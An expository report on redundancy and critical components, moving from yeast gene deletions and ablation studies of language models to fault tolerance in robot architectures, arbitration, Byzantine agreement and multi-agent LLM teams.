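Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes. In *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, Giaever, Chu and colleagues (2002) deleted nearly all of them, each in a separate strain. Only about 19 per cent were essential for growth in a rich medium, so the cells could apparently do without any one of the others.

One explanation for yeast gene deletions that have no visible effect is duplication, since many yeast genes have a near-copy elsewhere in the genome. Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues (2003), in *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*, estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of such deletions. Other explanations could account for a large share of them.

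Wagner (2005) argued in *Distributed robustness versus redundancy as causes of mutational robustness* that distributed compensation is at least as important as duplicate genes for robustness to mutations. For example, if a cell lacks one enzyme, its metabolism can often make the same end product by another route, even though no other enzyme does the same job. Wagner also pointed out that duplicate genes tend to diverge in function over time, which makes them less useful as backups.

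A third explanation is that the cell did not need the gene under the conditions of the experiment. A rich medium contains nutrients that a wild cell would have to make, so a gene for making one of them looks dispensable in the laboratory. Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008), in *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast*, grew the deletion strains under hundreds of chemical and environmental stresses. With these added conditions, 97 per cent of the deletions had a measurable effect on growth.

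This means the count of dispensable genes depends heavily on the test conditions. There is still evidence for robustness, because a cell that grows a little more slowly in one unusual chemical is still alive. But a part that matters in only 1 per cent of conditions has a 37 per cent chance of appearing useless in 100 randomly chosen ones. Similarly, if nothing happens when an engineer disconnects one of an agent's modules, other modules may have compensated for it, or the test may not have required it.

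### Switching off parts of a language model

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on trained neural networks with much better control, since they can read and change every value inside the network. The redundancy in these networks is also more like that of living things than that of engineered systems, because it develops during training without anyone designing it.

A typical language model is a stack of layers that share a running total, a long list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier words, and the other part, called an MLP, processes each position separately. Both add their results to the total:

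new total = old total + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next word. Since each layer only adds to the total, information from earlier layers can bypass a broken one. In this respect the stack is less fragile than the sense–model–plan–act pipeline, where a failed module stops information from reaching the modules after it.

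To find out what a part does, researchers use ablation. While the model is running, they replace the part's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated text, and then measure how the model's predictions change.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, did this for every layer of a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets). They used 1,209 prompts that the model had to complete with a fact, such as the sport a certain baseball player played. For each layer, they compared two quantities:

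- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred word.
- The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers ablate the layer and let all the later layers respond.

If the later layers did not respond to the removal of an output, the total effect on the score would equal the amount that output had directly added. If they depended on the missing output, the total effect should be larger. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller, so the later layers were making up for part of the loss. In the middle layers, where this was strongest, they restored about 70 per cent of it. Removing an output that had added 10 points to the score would therefore lower the score by only about three.

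The compensation came from two sources. Often a later attention layer contributed more than it had in the intact model, hence the paper's name for the effect, after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads. The rest came from some late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the preferred word. They lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the word was missing. Near layer 23 of 32, this smaller reduction accounted for almost all of the compensation, so a model can appear to have a backup when most of the recovery comes from weaker opposition.

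Ablating the first layers, however, had a large total effect on the score even though they had almost no direct effect on it, because every later layer works on what they produce.

An earlier study found similar backup behaviour in a small model and suggested that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They were puzzled that a model would withstand a kind of damage it would never meet in use. They speculate that training might occasionally break a layer, which would favour networks that could still work without it.

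### Uneven repair

These experiments removed whole layers and used only factual prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer, and measured the effects on general text like the models' training data. They defined self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the correct word's score and the change expected from the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

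Self-repair occurred in models of several sizes and families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. The network might compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one word and hardly at all for the loss of the same head on the next. On some words it overcorrected, and the score ended up higher than before the damage. An average of 70 per cent for one kind of prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how much the network will compensate in a particular case.

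Part of the effect has nothing to do with backups. Before a model calculates its scores, a step called LayerNorm divides the running total by its overall size, S. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, to S′, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies everything that remains. If only this step responds, the score changes by

change = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

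For a word with a score of 15, a head that contributed 0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, this gives 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the rescaling alone restores more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. This share matters less than it seems to, because the rescaling multiplies every word's score by the same factor and can't change which word scores highest.

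Another part came from small sets of neurons in the MLP layers that cancel some of the earlier components' output, and cancel less when that output is missing. Different neurons did this on different prompts, so no head had a fixed backup.

Rushing and Nanda discuss iterative inference as a possible explanation for why self-repair exists. On this view, successive layers keep refining the same prediction. A later layer that receives a worse prediction has more to correct, so it compensates for damage as a side effect of its normal work. They present the evidence as preliminary.

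Self-repair also complicates the study of networks, since a part can be important even though removing it changes little.

### Removing whole layers

A harsher test is to delete a layer permanently and see how well the model predicts ordinary text. This is usually measured by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely words.

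Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed layers from several models, including the older GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). The table gives some of the results, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Layers removed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 5 | 5.1% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 13 | 6.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15 | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5 and 15 | 11.8% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5, 13 and 15 | 22.3% |
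| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 and 2 | 422.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1, 2 and 3 | 111.8% |

Losing one middle layer of GPT-2 Medium does little harm, much as Minsky's description suggests. But the damage grows faster than the number of missing layers. Removing three layers together does 22.3 per cent damage, compared with a total of 17 per cent when each is removed alone. Each loss slightly distorts the input to the remaining layers, which makes the next loss more serious.

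Qwen3-8B is less regular. Removing layer 6 does about 30 times as much harm as removing layer 17, and removing layers 1, 2 and 3 does much less harm than removing only 1 and 2. Without layers 1 and 2, layer 3 may receive input unlike anything in its training and make the results worse. If so, it resembles a module that outputs wrong values and would do less harm if it output nothing.

Garcia tested whether layers are near-copies of one another by overwriting one layer with another and measuring how far the predictions shifted. In GPT-2 Medium, only 18 of the 276 possible pairs were nearly interchangeable, and all the worst pairs included the first or last layer. In Qwen3-8B, no neighbouring pair came close. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs were nearly interchangeable, but the least harmful removal Garcia found still raised perplexity by 9.2 per cent, so two similar layers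 evidently both contribute.

In larger models, the first layers can be indispensable. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, found that removing one of the first few layers of a deep language model raised perplexity above 10,000, which makes the model useless. They report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have 80 layers each. Losing any one of many other layers might do only modest harm to an agent built on such a model, but losing one of the first few could disable it.

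Researchers disagree about which layers matter most after the first. Chen and Wei found that removing one of these layers does more damage the later it comes. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models*, review earlier work in which deep layers, apart from the last, were easier to remove. In one case, Llama-2-70B kept high accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 40 per cent of its layers removed. Some of the disagreement may come from how performance was measured, since a model can still choose the right option on an exam after becoming worse at predicting the exact wording of ordinary text.

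Skipping layers does more harm on tasks with many steps, because each step depends on earlier ones and small errors add up. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, skipped layers while models solved school maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B kept 82 per cent of its original score with two layers skipped, but only 42 per cent with four.

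LLaDA, a model of similar size, kept 94 per cent of its score with six layers skipped. Most language models learn to predict the next word, but LLaDA is a diffusion model, trained to restore whole passages from corrupted versions. Its early layers each changed the running total's direction very little, so it could do without several of them. A third model, Dream-7B, also had diffusion training but started from Qwen2.5's weights, and it tolerated skipping less well than LLaDA. A network's redundancy therefore seems to depend on its training, including the earliest stages. The evidence is thin, since LLaDA was the only diffusion model of comparable size trained from scratch that Goel and colleagues knew of.

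This kind of redundancy is a by-product, and designers may remove it. Chen and Wei regard redundant layers as wasted capacity and propose a network design that depends more on its early layers.

### One weight in seven billion

Removing a part far smaller than a layer can disable a language model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-7B could no longer produce meaningful text after they deleted one of its about 7 billion weights. Its accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to the level of guessing. Deleting 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

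The weight matters so much because it is in an early layer, where it helps produce one enormous value in the running total. The later layers pass that value along and have come to depend on it, so deleting the weight disturbs all of them. When the researchers restored the enormous value but left the weight out, the model recovered only about 42 per cent of its lost accuracy, so the weight must also have other effects.

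Similar concentrations occur in models that divide their work among many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each word. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in one Qwen3 model made its output repetitive and uninformative.

Average results can conceal such parts completely. Let sᵢ be the share of a function's signal that comes from part *i*, with the shares of all N parts adding up to 1. If one part fails at random, the average loss is

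(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N = 1/N

which doesn't depend on how the shares are distributed. In a machine with 100 equal parts, the average loss is 1 per cent. In a machine where one part supplies 60 per cent of the signal and the other 99 share the rest, it is also 1 per cent, but a single failure can remove more than half of the signal. Testing ten parts chosen at random would miss the crucial one nine times out of ten.

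On the two scores from the start of this report, Llama-7B has an average A close to 1 for the random loss of a weight and a worst case W(1) close to 0. If a million of its weights failed at random, the chance that the super weight was among them would be about one in 7,000. That risk may be acceptable for accidental memory faults, but the low chance of a random hit doesn't protect the model against an attacker or a compression program that rounds large weights carelessly.

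Yu and colleagues find a critical weight by running the model once, looking for the abnormally large value, and tracing it back to the weight that produced it. This avoids testing every weight in turn, which would be impractical. The obvious way to protect the weight is to duplicate it, since three copies of one number take up almost no memory.

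## Avoiding a single critical module

Llama-7B came to depend on one weight, though no one designed it to. When people assemble an agent from separate modules, they can look for the critical ones in the design.

### Cut sets

A cut set is a set of modules whose combined failure stops the agent. It is minimal if restoring any one of them would make the agent work again. A single critical module is a minimal cut set with one member.

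Suppose the hospital robot has seven modules. A camera and a laser both detect obstacles, and either is enough. A wheel counter and a marker reader both give the robot's position, and again either is enough. The robot also needs its planner and both of its drive motors. It works if

(camera or laser) and (counter or marker reader) and planner and left motor and right motor

Each of these five conditions gives one minimal cut set:

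- the planner
- the left motor
- the right motor
- the camera and the laser together
- the counter and the marker reader together

If every module fails with probability 0.01, independently of the others, the robot's probability of failure is about 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.01² = 0.0302. The three single modules account for more than 99 per cent of that, so a third obstacle sensor would make almost no difference. A spare planner would remove about a third of the risk, but the switch that chooses between the planners would become a critical module too.

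This list assumes that a failed module produces no output, so modules that produce wrong output need a separate list. If the robot stops whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, a laser with a scratched window can keep it standing in an empty corridor. The laser is then a critical module, even though the robot could keep working if the laser produced no output at all. If the robot stops only when both sensors report an obstacle, a single sensor that misses obstacles can cause a collision.

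### Critical modules missing from the diagram

A block diagram shows modules as boxes and messages as arrows, but it usually omits the resources that all the modules share. A shared resource can make two modules that look harmless in the diagram act as a single critical module.

A shared power supply can create a common-cause failure. If a robot's camera and laser run off the same voltage converter, losing the converter disables both sensors and blinds the robot.

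Clocks, memory and message formats are easier to overlook:

- If the robot's central clock jumps ahead by a minute while the sensors stamp their readings with their own clocks, the planner discards every reading as out of date.
- If all modules exchange data through one area of memory, a module that writes in the wrong place can corrupt the data of all the others.
- If an update changes a distance from centimetres to metres, every module that still expects centimetres gets it wrong by a factor of 100, and so do the backups.

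Each module may pass its own tests in all three cases, so engineers look for such dependencies with fault injection, causing faults on purpose and watching what happens. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between language-model agents, this is necessary because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Existing tools can lose, delay, duplicate or corrupt messages on a real network. Cutting off each shared resource in turn is a practical test for single critical modules, because there are far fewer shared resources than combinations of faults.

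### Brooks's layers

In the sense–model–plan–act pipeline, every stage is a critical module. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks divided the work by behaviour instead of by stage, a design he called the subsumption architecture. Each layer links sensing to action, and the builder debugs one layer before adding the next. His robot had three:

1. Layer 0 avoids contact. A module called Feelforce treats every object the sonars detect as a repelling force, and another, Runaway, moves the robot away when the total force becomes significant. A third module, Collide, halts the robot if something is dead ahead.
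2. Layer 1 wanders. Wander picks a new heading every ten seconds or so, and Avoid combines the heading with the repelling force to steer round obstacles.
3. Layer 2 explores. It picks a distant place that looks reachable and sends Avoid headings towards it, which replace the random ones.

A higher layer takes control through two kinds of wire. A suppressing wire ends at a module's input and replaces the usual signal with its own for a preset time. An inhibiting wire ends at a module's output and blocks it for a preset time. For example, Avoid suppresses Runaway's commands on their way to Turn, the module that turns the robot, while Runaway keeps computing them.

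The preset time makes the design fault-tolerant because a higher layer stays in control only while it keeps sending signals. If it crashes, its last suppression expires and the lower layer's commands get through again, without any module detecting the crash.

| Layers running | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | Heads for distant open spaces and detours around people |
| 0 and 1 | Wanders without hitting things |
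| 0 only | Finds an empty space and stays there until something approaches |

Brooks ran the robot in each of these configurations, so the lower layers work alone. The physical robot hit nothing in several hours of operation, though he admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. He reports no test in which a layer crashed while the robot was running.

The protection works in only one direction, because the higher layers use the lower ones. Brooks's design therefore made planning non-critical but left several other modules critical. The Avoid module issues a heading only after it receives a force from Feelforce, and Runaway needs the same force. If Feelforce stopped sending it, the robot would stop moving, whichever layers were still running. Every command also passes through the Turn and Forward modules. The robot had one main processor on board and one radio link to the computer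 that did most of the processing. Brooks suggested giving each new layer its own processor, but at that stage a single machine simulated them all.

### A higher layer that sends wrong commands

Brooks claimed this kind of robustness only for a higher layer that can't produce results in time. A suppressing wire takes effect whenever a signal arrives, whatever the signal contains, so a layer that sends wrong commands keeps control as long as it keeps sending them.

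In a mild case he describes, sonar errors sometimes made layer 2 choose a goal on the far side of a wall. The robot drove towards the wall until the attraction of the goal and the repulsion of the wall nearly cancelled out, and then stood still. After a few seconds, a module that monitors whether the robot is idle started a search for a new goal. The robot recovered because this error happened to produce a symptom that another module was monitoring.

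It would be worse if Avoid jammed and kept sending "straight ahead". Avoid would then suppress Runaway permanently, so the robot would no longer retreat from people walking towards it. Searching for a new goal wouldn't help, because the new headings would also go through Avoid. But Collide could still halt the robot, since its wire runs directly to Forward and nothing in layer 1 suppresses it. This suggests that in layered designs, the most important safety function should have a path to the motors that no higher layer can block.

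### Choosing one action

Modules can compute in parallel, but a robot with one set of wheels can move in only one direction at a time. An arbiter has to choose the direction, and the arbiter can become the new critical module. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of language models, where the designer has to give one agent authority over each kind of decision or specify a rule for combining outputs, such as a vote.

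Brooks's wires amount to a fixed order of priority among layers. No central module applies this order, but it doesn't allow a compromise between layers. The highest layer that sends a signal overrides the layer below, even if its action is only slightly better by its own criteria and much worse by those of the lower layer.

DAMN, the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, used weighted votes to steer test vehicles in the 1990s. Each behaviour gave every possible steering command a vote between −1 and +1. The arbiter multiplied the votes by the behaviours' weights, added them up, and chose the command with the highest total. The votes in this example are invented, but the weights are among those tried on the vehicles.

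| Command | Goal seeker (weight 0.25) | Obstacle avoider (weight 0.75) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.875 |
| Soft left | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.875 |
| Straight | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.400 |
| Soft right | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.875 |
| Hard right | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.100 |

The vehicle turns gently left, which suits both behaviours fairly well. Averaging the behaviours' preferred directions can fail badly, because if one behaviour steers left of a tree and another steers right of it, the average direction leads into the tree.

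The weights also determine which faults the vote can mask. In this example, the goal seeker can't change the result however it votes. But if the obstacle avoider jams and votes +1 for hard right and −1 for everything else, the vehicle turns hard right. When the weights add up to 1, any behaviour with a weight above one half can outvote all the others together. Giving the safety behaviour a large weight, even for good reasons, therefore makes it a critical module.

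The arbiter is another critical module, but a simple one that only adds numbers and picks the largest. *Critical Analysis of Programming in Societies of Behaviors* (Cudhea, 1986) compares four early robot projects and describes the trade-off in making the arbiter do more. With a simple arbiter, each behaviour has to calculate how relevant its proposal is, which requires information about the other behaviours. Leslie Kaelbling of the research institute SRI therefore preferred arbiters that use a model of the world to evaluate the proposals. She arranged them in a tree, with the arbiter at the root controlling the vehicle. These arbiters make behaviours easier to write separately, but they also make the most critical module much more complicated.

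Cudhea also argues that overlapping strategies make a robot robust, because others can take over "once a failed strategy gets out of the way". A strategy that has jammed is much harder to get out of the way than one that has crashed.

### Selection without a centre

Modules can also use mutual inhibition to determine which of them stays active. Each module sends every other module a weakening signal in proportion to its own strength. The strongest module weakens the others more than they weaken it, until only it is active.

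Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney, who study how brains select actions, pointed out in 1999 that connecting every module to every other takes a lot of wiring. With n modules, it takes n(n − 1) links. A central selector needs only 2n links, one from each module and one back to it.

| Modules | Links with mutual inhibition | Links with a central selector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
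| 100 | 9,900 | 200 |

Adding an eleventh module to a system of ten takes 20 new links if the modules all inhibit one another, but two if a selector chooses among them. Redgrave and his colleagues proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as a central selector in vertebrates.

A selector that needs little wiring can still be a critical module. If the modules inhibit each other instead, the agent loses only one action when a module dies. But a module that jams at full strength inhibits all the others permanently, so every module is critical in that kind of failure. The network needs some way to end a winning module's control, such as a time limit.

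### Agreement among members that may be faulty

Members of a group can also decide on an action by exchanging messages until they agree. The hardest fault to handle is a member sending different values to different members. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a thought experiment about an army whose generals include traitors. It can happen without malice, for instance if a weak electrical signal reads as 1 at one receiver and 0 at another.

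Three members can't withstand one such fault. Suppose A sends a reading to B and C, which then compare what they received. B received 1, but C reports having received 0. Either A sent different values or C is misreporting, and B can't tell which.

Four members can agree on a reading even if one of them is faulty. A sends its reading to B, C and D. Each of them passes on what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of its three values. If A is faulty and sends 1, 1 and 0, the others each end up with two 1s and a 0, so they all settle on 1. If D is faulty, B and C each have two correct values out of three.

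In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without unforgeable signatures, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f arbitrarily faulty ones. Only 2f + 1 copies are needed if there is a trusted voter. Withstanding two faults without a trusted voter therefore takes seven members instead of five. It also takes several rounds of messages, which a moving robot may not have time for.

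The bound also assumes that every member can message every other directly. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) considers teams in which agents exchange messages only with their neighbours. If such a team forms a line, a faulty agent in the middle controls every message between the two ends, however many members the team has.

Some results for language models appear to beat the bound, but they don't contradict the theorem, which concerns values that members can learn only from each other. A language model can often work out the answer to a question by itself. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tests teams of seven, with two malicious members when the agents are conventional programs and six when they are language models. It reports that the language models are more sceptical of wrong messages and do better across various team structures. However,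 six malicious members leave only one honest agent, so the test measures whether that agent resists being misled, not whether honest agents agree.

### Robots that take over stalled tasks

A group can manage without formal agreement if it can tolerate some duplicated work. *ALLIANCE* describes software for controlling a team of robots with no leader and no central record of the situation. Lynne Parker developed it at MIT under Brooks, and every robot runs its own copy.

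Each robot has a number for every task it can do, called its motivation. Motivation starts at zero and grows over time while the robot's sensors show that the task still needs doing. When it passes a threshold, the robot starts the task and blocks its own motivation for other tasks. Two rules divide up the work:

- Impatience is the rate at which motivation grows. It is fast if nobody is doing the task and slower if a teammate has broadcast that it is.
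- Acquiescence is the willingness to give up. A robot drops a task if it has tried for long enough and a teammate has started on it, or if the task simply takes too long.

Suppose the threshold is 100, and motivation grows by 5 a second for an unclaimed task and 1 a second for a claimed one. A robot then starts an unclaimed task after 20 seconds, but gives a teammate who has claimed a task 100 seconds to show results.

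Parker gives the example of two robots unloading a truck. Robot A moves boxes from the truck to a storage area, and robot B moves them on to conveyor belts. A's camera gets dirty, so A stops finding boxes but keeps broadcasting that it is unloading. Because no new boxes reach the storage area, B's impatience builds up until it takes over the unloading. A then gives up the task, without either robot having diagnosed the camera problem.

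This deals with the problem of jammed modules in mutual inhibition, because A's claim to the task holds B back only for a limited time, and B's sensor readings eventually override A's broadcasts. The robots can also keep working if radio communication fails. A robot that receives no messages from a teammate for a set period assumes that the teammate has stopped working, so the robots may duplicate work, but they don't all wait for each other.

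The design assumes that robots don't lie and aren't hostile. It also relies on each robot's sensors to detect whether a task still needs doing, so a robot that wrongly senses that a task is finished will leave it undone. Parker accepts that negotiating the division of work in advance could be more efficient, and suggests combining the two approaches. The evidence comes from small demonstrations reported in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation* (Parker, 1994), in which physical robots cleaned up a mock hazardous waste spill and pushed a box. In some runs, a task or a robot failed.

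### Teams of language models with a faulty member

Builders of language-model agents often divide a job among several copies of a model with different instructions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested how much damage one faulty member does in three kinds of team:

- In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next, as in a pipeline.
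- In a flat team, all agents exchange messages as equals.
- In a hierarchical team, agents discuss the work with each other under a higher-level agent.

The researchers tested two existing linear teams, two flat ones and two hierarchical ones, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on four tasks: programming, tricky arithmetic, translation and judging texts. They made one agent faulty, without warning the others, by either rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or altering a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message it sent. Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in linear teams, 10.5 per cent in flat ones and 5.5 per cent in hierarchical ones.

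Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of the answer from agents working on the same subtask. If so, the hierarchy helps because it combines redundant workers with an agent that judges between their answers. The injected errors sometimes improved results, by up to 12.1 per cent in a debate system where two agents argue before a judge.

The result is weaker evidence for hierarchies than it appears. The faulty agent was always a worker, such as a coder or a debater, so the experiment didn't test the loss of the coordinator, which gave the final answer. In addition, one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming, the task that suffered most from faults, which may have skewed the comparison.

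To help the more vulnerable teams, the researchers told every agent to challenge what it received and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Together, these changes recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance. But an inspector that can rewrite every message could also do a great deal of damage if it were faulty.

Studies of the coordinator, usually called the orchestrator, reach a different conclusion. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026), a survey of agent architectures, calls it a "critical single point of failure". *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) examined failures in four kinds of team, including research, programming and web-browsing teams. It attributes them mainly to the collapse of the orchestrator, which loses track of the overall plan in long tasks, rather than to a lack of tools.

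*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a simple model to show when a central coordinating hub is worth having. In the model, n agents each do part of a job, and each makes an error with probability p. Without checks, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A hub that catches a fraction d of the errors reduces this to 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ. For ten agents with p = 0.02, the job fails 18.3 per cent of the time without a hub and 4.9 per cent of the time with a hub that catches 75 per cent of errors.

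The theorem assumes that the hub never fails. If the hub ruins a fraction h of the jobs, the failure rate becomes 1 − (1 − h) × 0.951. The team with a hub does better only if h is below about 14 per cent. An orchestrator that often loses the plan in long tasks could ruin a larger share of jobs than that.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also cites measurements in which errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4 in centrally coordinated ones. These figures are hard to interpret because *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines error amplification in two ways, one based on the team's error rate compared with a single agent's and the other on extra computation. An error rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so a 17.2-fold increase is possible only if a single agent errs less than 6 per cent of the time.

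A hub can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors in a team like an infection. Let b be the rate at which an agent passes an error to each agent it communicates with, and r the rate at which an agent recovers from one. An error spreads at first if

b × ρ > r

where ρ measures how well connected the team is (it is the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections). For ten agents with two-way messages, ρ is about 1.9 in a chain, 3 with a hub and nine workers, and 9 if everyone talks to everyone. With b = 0.2 and r = 0.5, an error dies out in the chain but spreads in the other two. In the paper's experiments, errors saturated rapidly in highly connected teams and teams with a hub, and built up more slowly in decentralised ones.

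A chain does badly with a faulty agent because no other agent corrects its work, while a hub can correct errors or pass them to every agent. In a study that injected faults into three team architectures, stronger models didn't consistently make the teams more robust, and the routes that messages took could determine whether an error stayed local. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly concludes from this study that the choice of structure should be tested on the actual job.

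### A telescope that depends on its health monitor

Many agents avoid depending on a language model by keeping simpler methods in reserve. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe a controller for a solar telescope in eastern China in which a language model decides what to observe. It has four levels:

- At level 0, a remote language model makes the decisions.
- At level 1, a smaller model at the station takes over, and the modules that analyse clouds, flares and image quality send plain summaries.
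- At level 2, the telescope's older rule-based system takes over.
- At level 3, people operate the telescope.

A component called HealthMonitor regularly checks whether the language model responds. After three failed checks in a row, each with a five-second limit, the controller drops to level 1 in less than a minute. It returns to level 0 after one successful call.

Tong and colleagues don't discuss what happens if HealthMonitor fails. If it crashes while the remote model is working, the crash has no immediate effect and may go unnoticed. When the connection later drops, nothing triggers the switch, and the decision layer could keep waiting for a model that isn't responding. HealthMonitor and the remote connection would then form a cut set of two, and the lower levels wouldn't help until a person stepped in.

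HealthMonitor can also miss a problem while working as intended. If two out of every three checks fail in a regular pattern, there are never three failures in a row, so the controller stays at level 0 even though the connection is down most of the time. A model that answers promptly but badly passes every check. Six layers of protection, from software limits to mechanical stops, are meant to block dangerous commands, but a harmless, useless command can get through. For example, a model that kept pausing observations under a clear sky would break no safety rule but would collect less data than the old automation. The claim that the system never becomes less capable than the old automation is therefore too strong.

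The older rule-based system is critical beyond level 2 because it also checks every command the language model issues. If the rule-based system fails, all three automatic levels stop. The local model is also untested in its role because the station doesn't yet have the hardware to run it.

Brooks's timed suppression would be better than adding a second monitor to watch HealthMonitor, because the second monitor would then become the critical module. The rule-based system could run all the time, and each valid command from the language model could override it for a short period, such as a minute. If the model, the connection or the override mechanism stopped transmitting commands, control would return to the rules automatically. Wrong commands would still need separate checks.

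### Critical modules worth keeping

Removing every critical module is rarely the best use of money. Removing one is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose the hospital robot's planner has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, and each failure costs £500 in repairs and a porter's time. A perfect backup would save £10 a year, which wouldn't pay for a second computer. If the same planner flew on a £300 million space probe, where its failure would end the mission, the backup would be worth up to £6 million a year.

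A backup can also make other parts fail more often. Suppose the robot's battery has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each year, and a second battery would remove that risk. If the extra weight raised each of its two drive motors' yearly chance of failure from 1 to 1.3 per cent, it would add 0.6 percentage points of risk, so the robot would be slightly more reliable with one battery.

Whether a module is critical also depends on what counts as the agent. A planner is critical to a single robot, but if a hospital has thirty robots that take over each other's stalled deliveries, a planner crash removes only a thirtieth of its delivery capacity. The hospital can leave each robot with one planner and spend its money on backups for what the robots share, such as the charging station, the wireless network and the floor plan.

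## Acting without a full model of the situation

Inside a single robot, the planner, the steering and the obstacle checks may all rely on one situation model, an internal description of the robot's surroundings and how they will change. If the model is wrong, they all act on the same mistake. In the 1980s, several researchers concluded that an agent should mostly do without a complete model of this kind. Their argument has four steps:

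1. A complete situation model feeds every action, so its errors can reach every action.
2. Such a model is always partly wrong or out of date.
3. Most actions depend on only a few features of the scene.
4. The agent should therefore sense those features directly when it acts.

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked in ordinary offices without supervision or a full model of their surroundings. The slogan for this approach was that the world is its own best model. The robots' modules sensed the world directly instead of passing descriptions of it to one another.

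### Pengi

Agre and Chapman (1987) applied a similar idea in *Pengi*, a program that plays the video game Pengo. In the game, a penguin moves through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and it dies if a bee gets close enough. The penguin and the bees can all kick blocks, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits.

Spector, in *Situated Activity*, a set of course notes, illustrates the approach with two rules:

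- When you are being chased, run away.
- If you run into a wall, kick through it.

A conventional plan would be to work out the direction away from the nearest bee, run that way until there is a wall, and kick through it. If a second bee appears ahead, a program carrying out that plan keeps running towards it. The penguin's rules instead apply afresh at every moment, so it can turn round. Neither rule contains a loop, but the penguin may run, kick and run again because a bee is still chasing it.

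Pengi also identifies things by their relation to the agent and their role in what the agent is doing. It uses descriptions such as "the block I'm pushing", whereas a conventional model would record that block 213 is at certain coordinates. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, calls this deictic representation.

Identifying objects by their relation to the agent makes some errors less harmful. If the hospital robot's stored position is wrong by four metres, everything on its map is four metres from where the robot expects it. The description "the bed in front of me" stays correct because it doesn't depend on the robot's coordinates.

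Agre's argument for deciding what to do anew at every moment depends on everyday life being almost entirely routine and the world being mostly benign. People help keep them that way. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) study how agents need less computation because of the conventions they maintain in their surroundings. For example, if hospital staff always park beds on the right, a robot can follow the left-hand wall without a map of the beds. The robot then depends on the staff's habits, which can fail like any other part of the system.

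### How far a modelling error spreads

The first two steps of the argument, taken together, are weaker than they look. Suppose a model contains 200 facts, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that the whole model is right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. But if an action uses only four of the facts, there is a 96 per cent chance that all four are correct, so errors elsewhere in the model usually don't affect it.

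An error affects every action only if it is in something that every action uses, such as the robot's clock or its estimate of its own position. A crash in the modelling module also affects every action.

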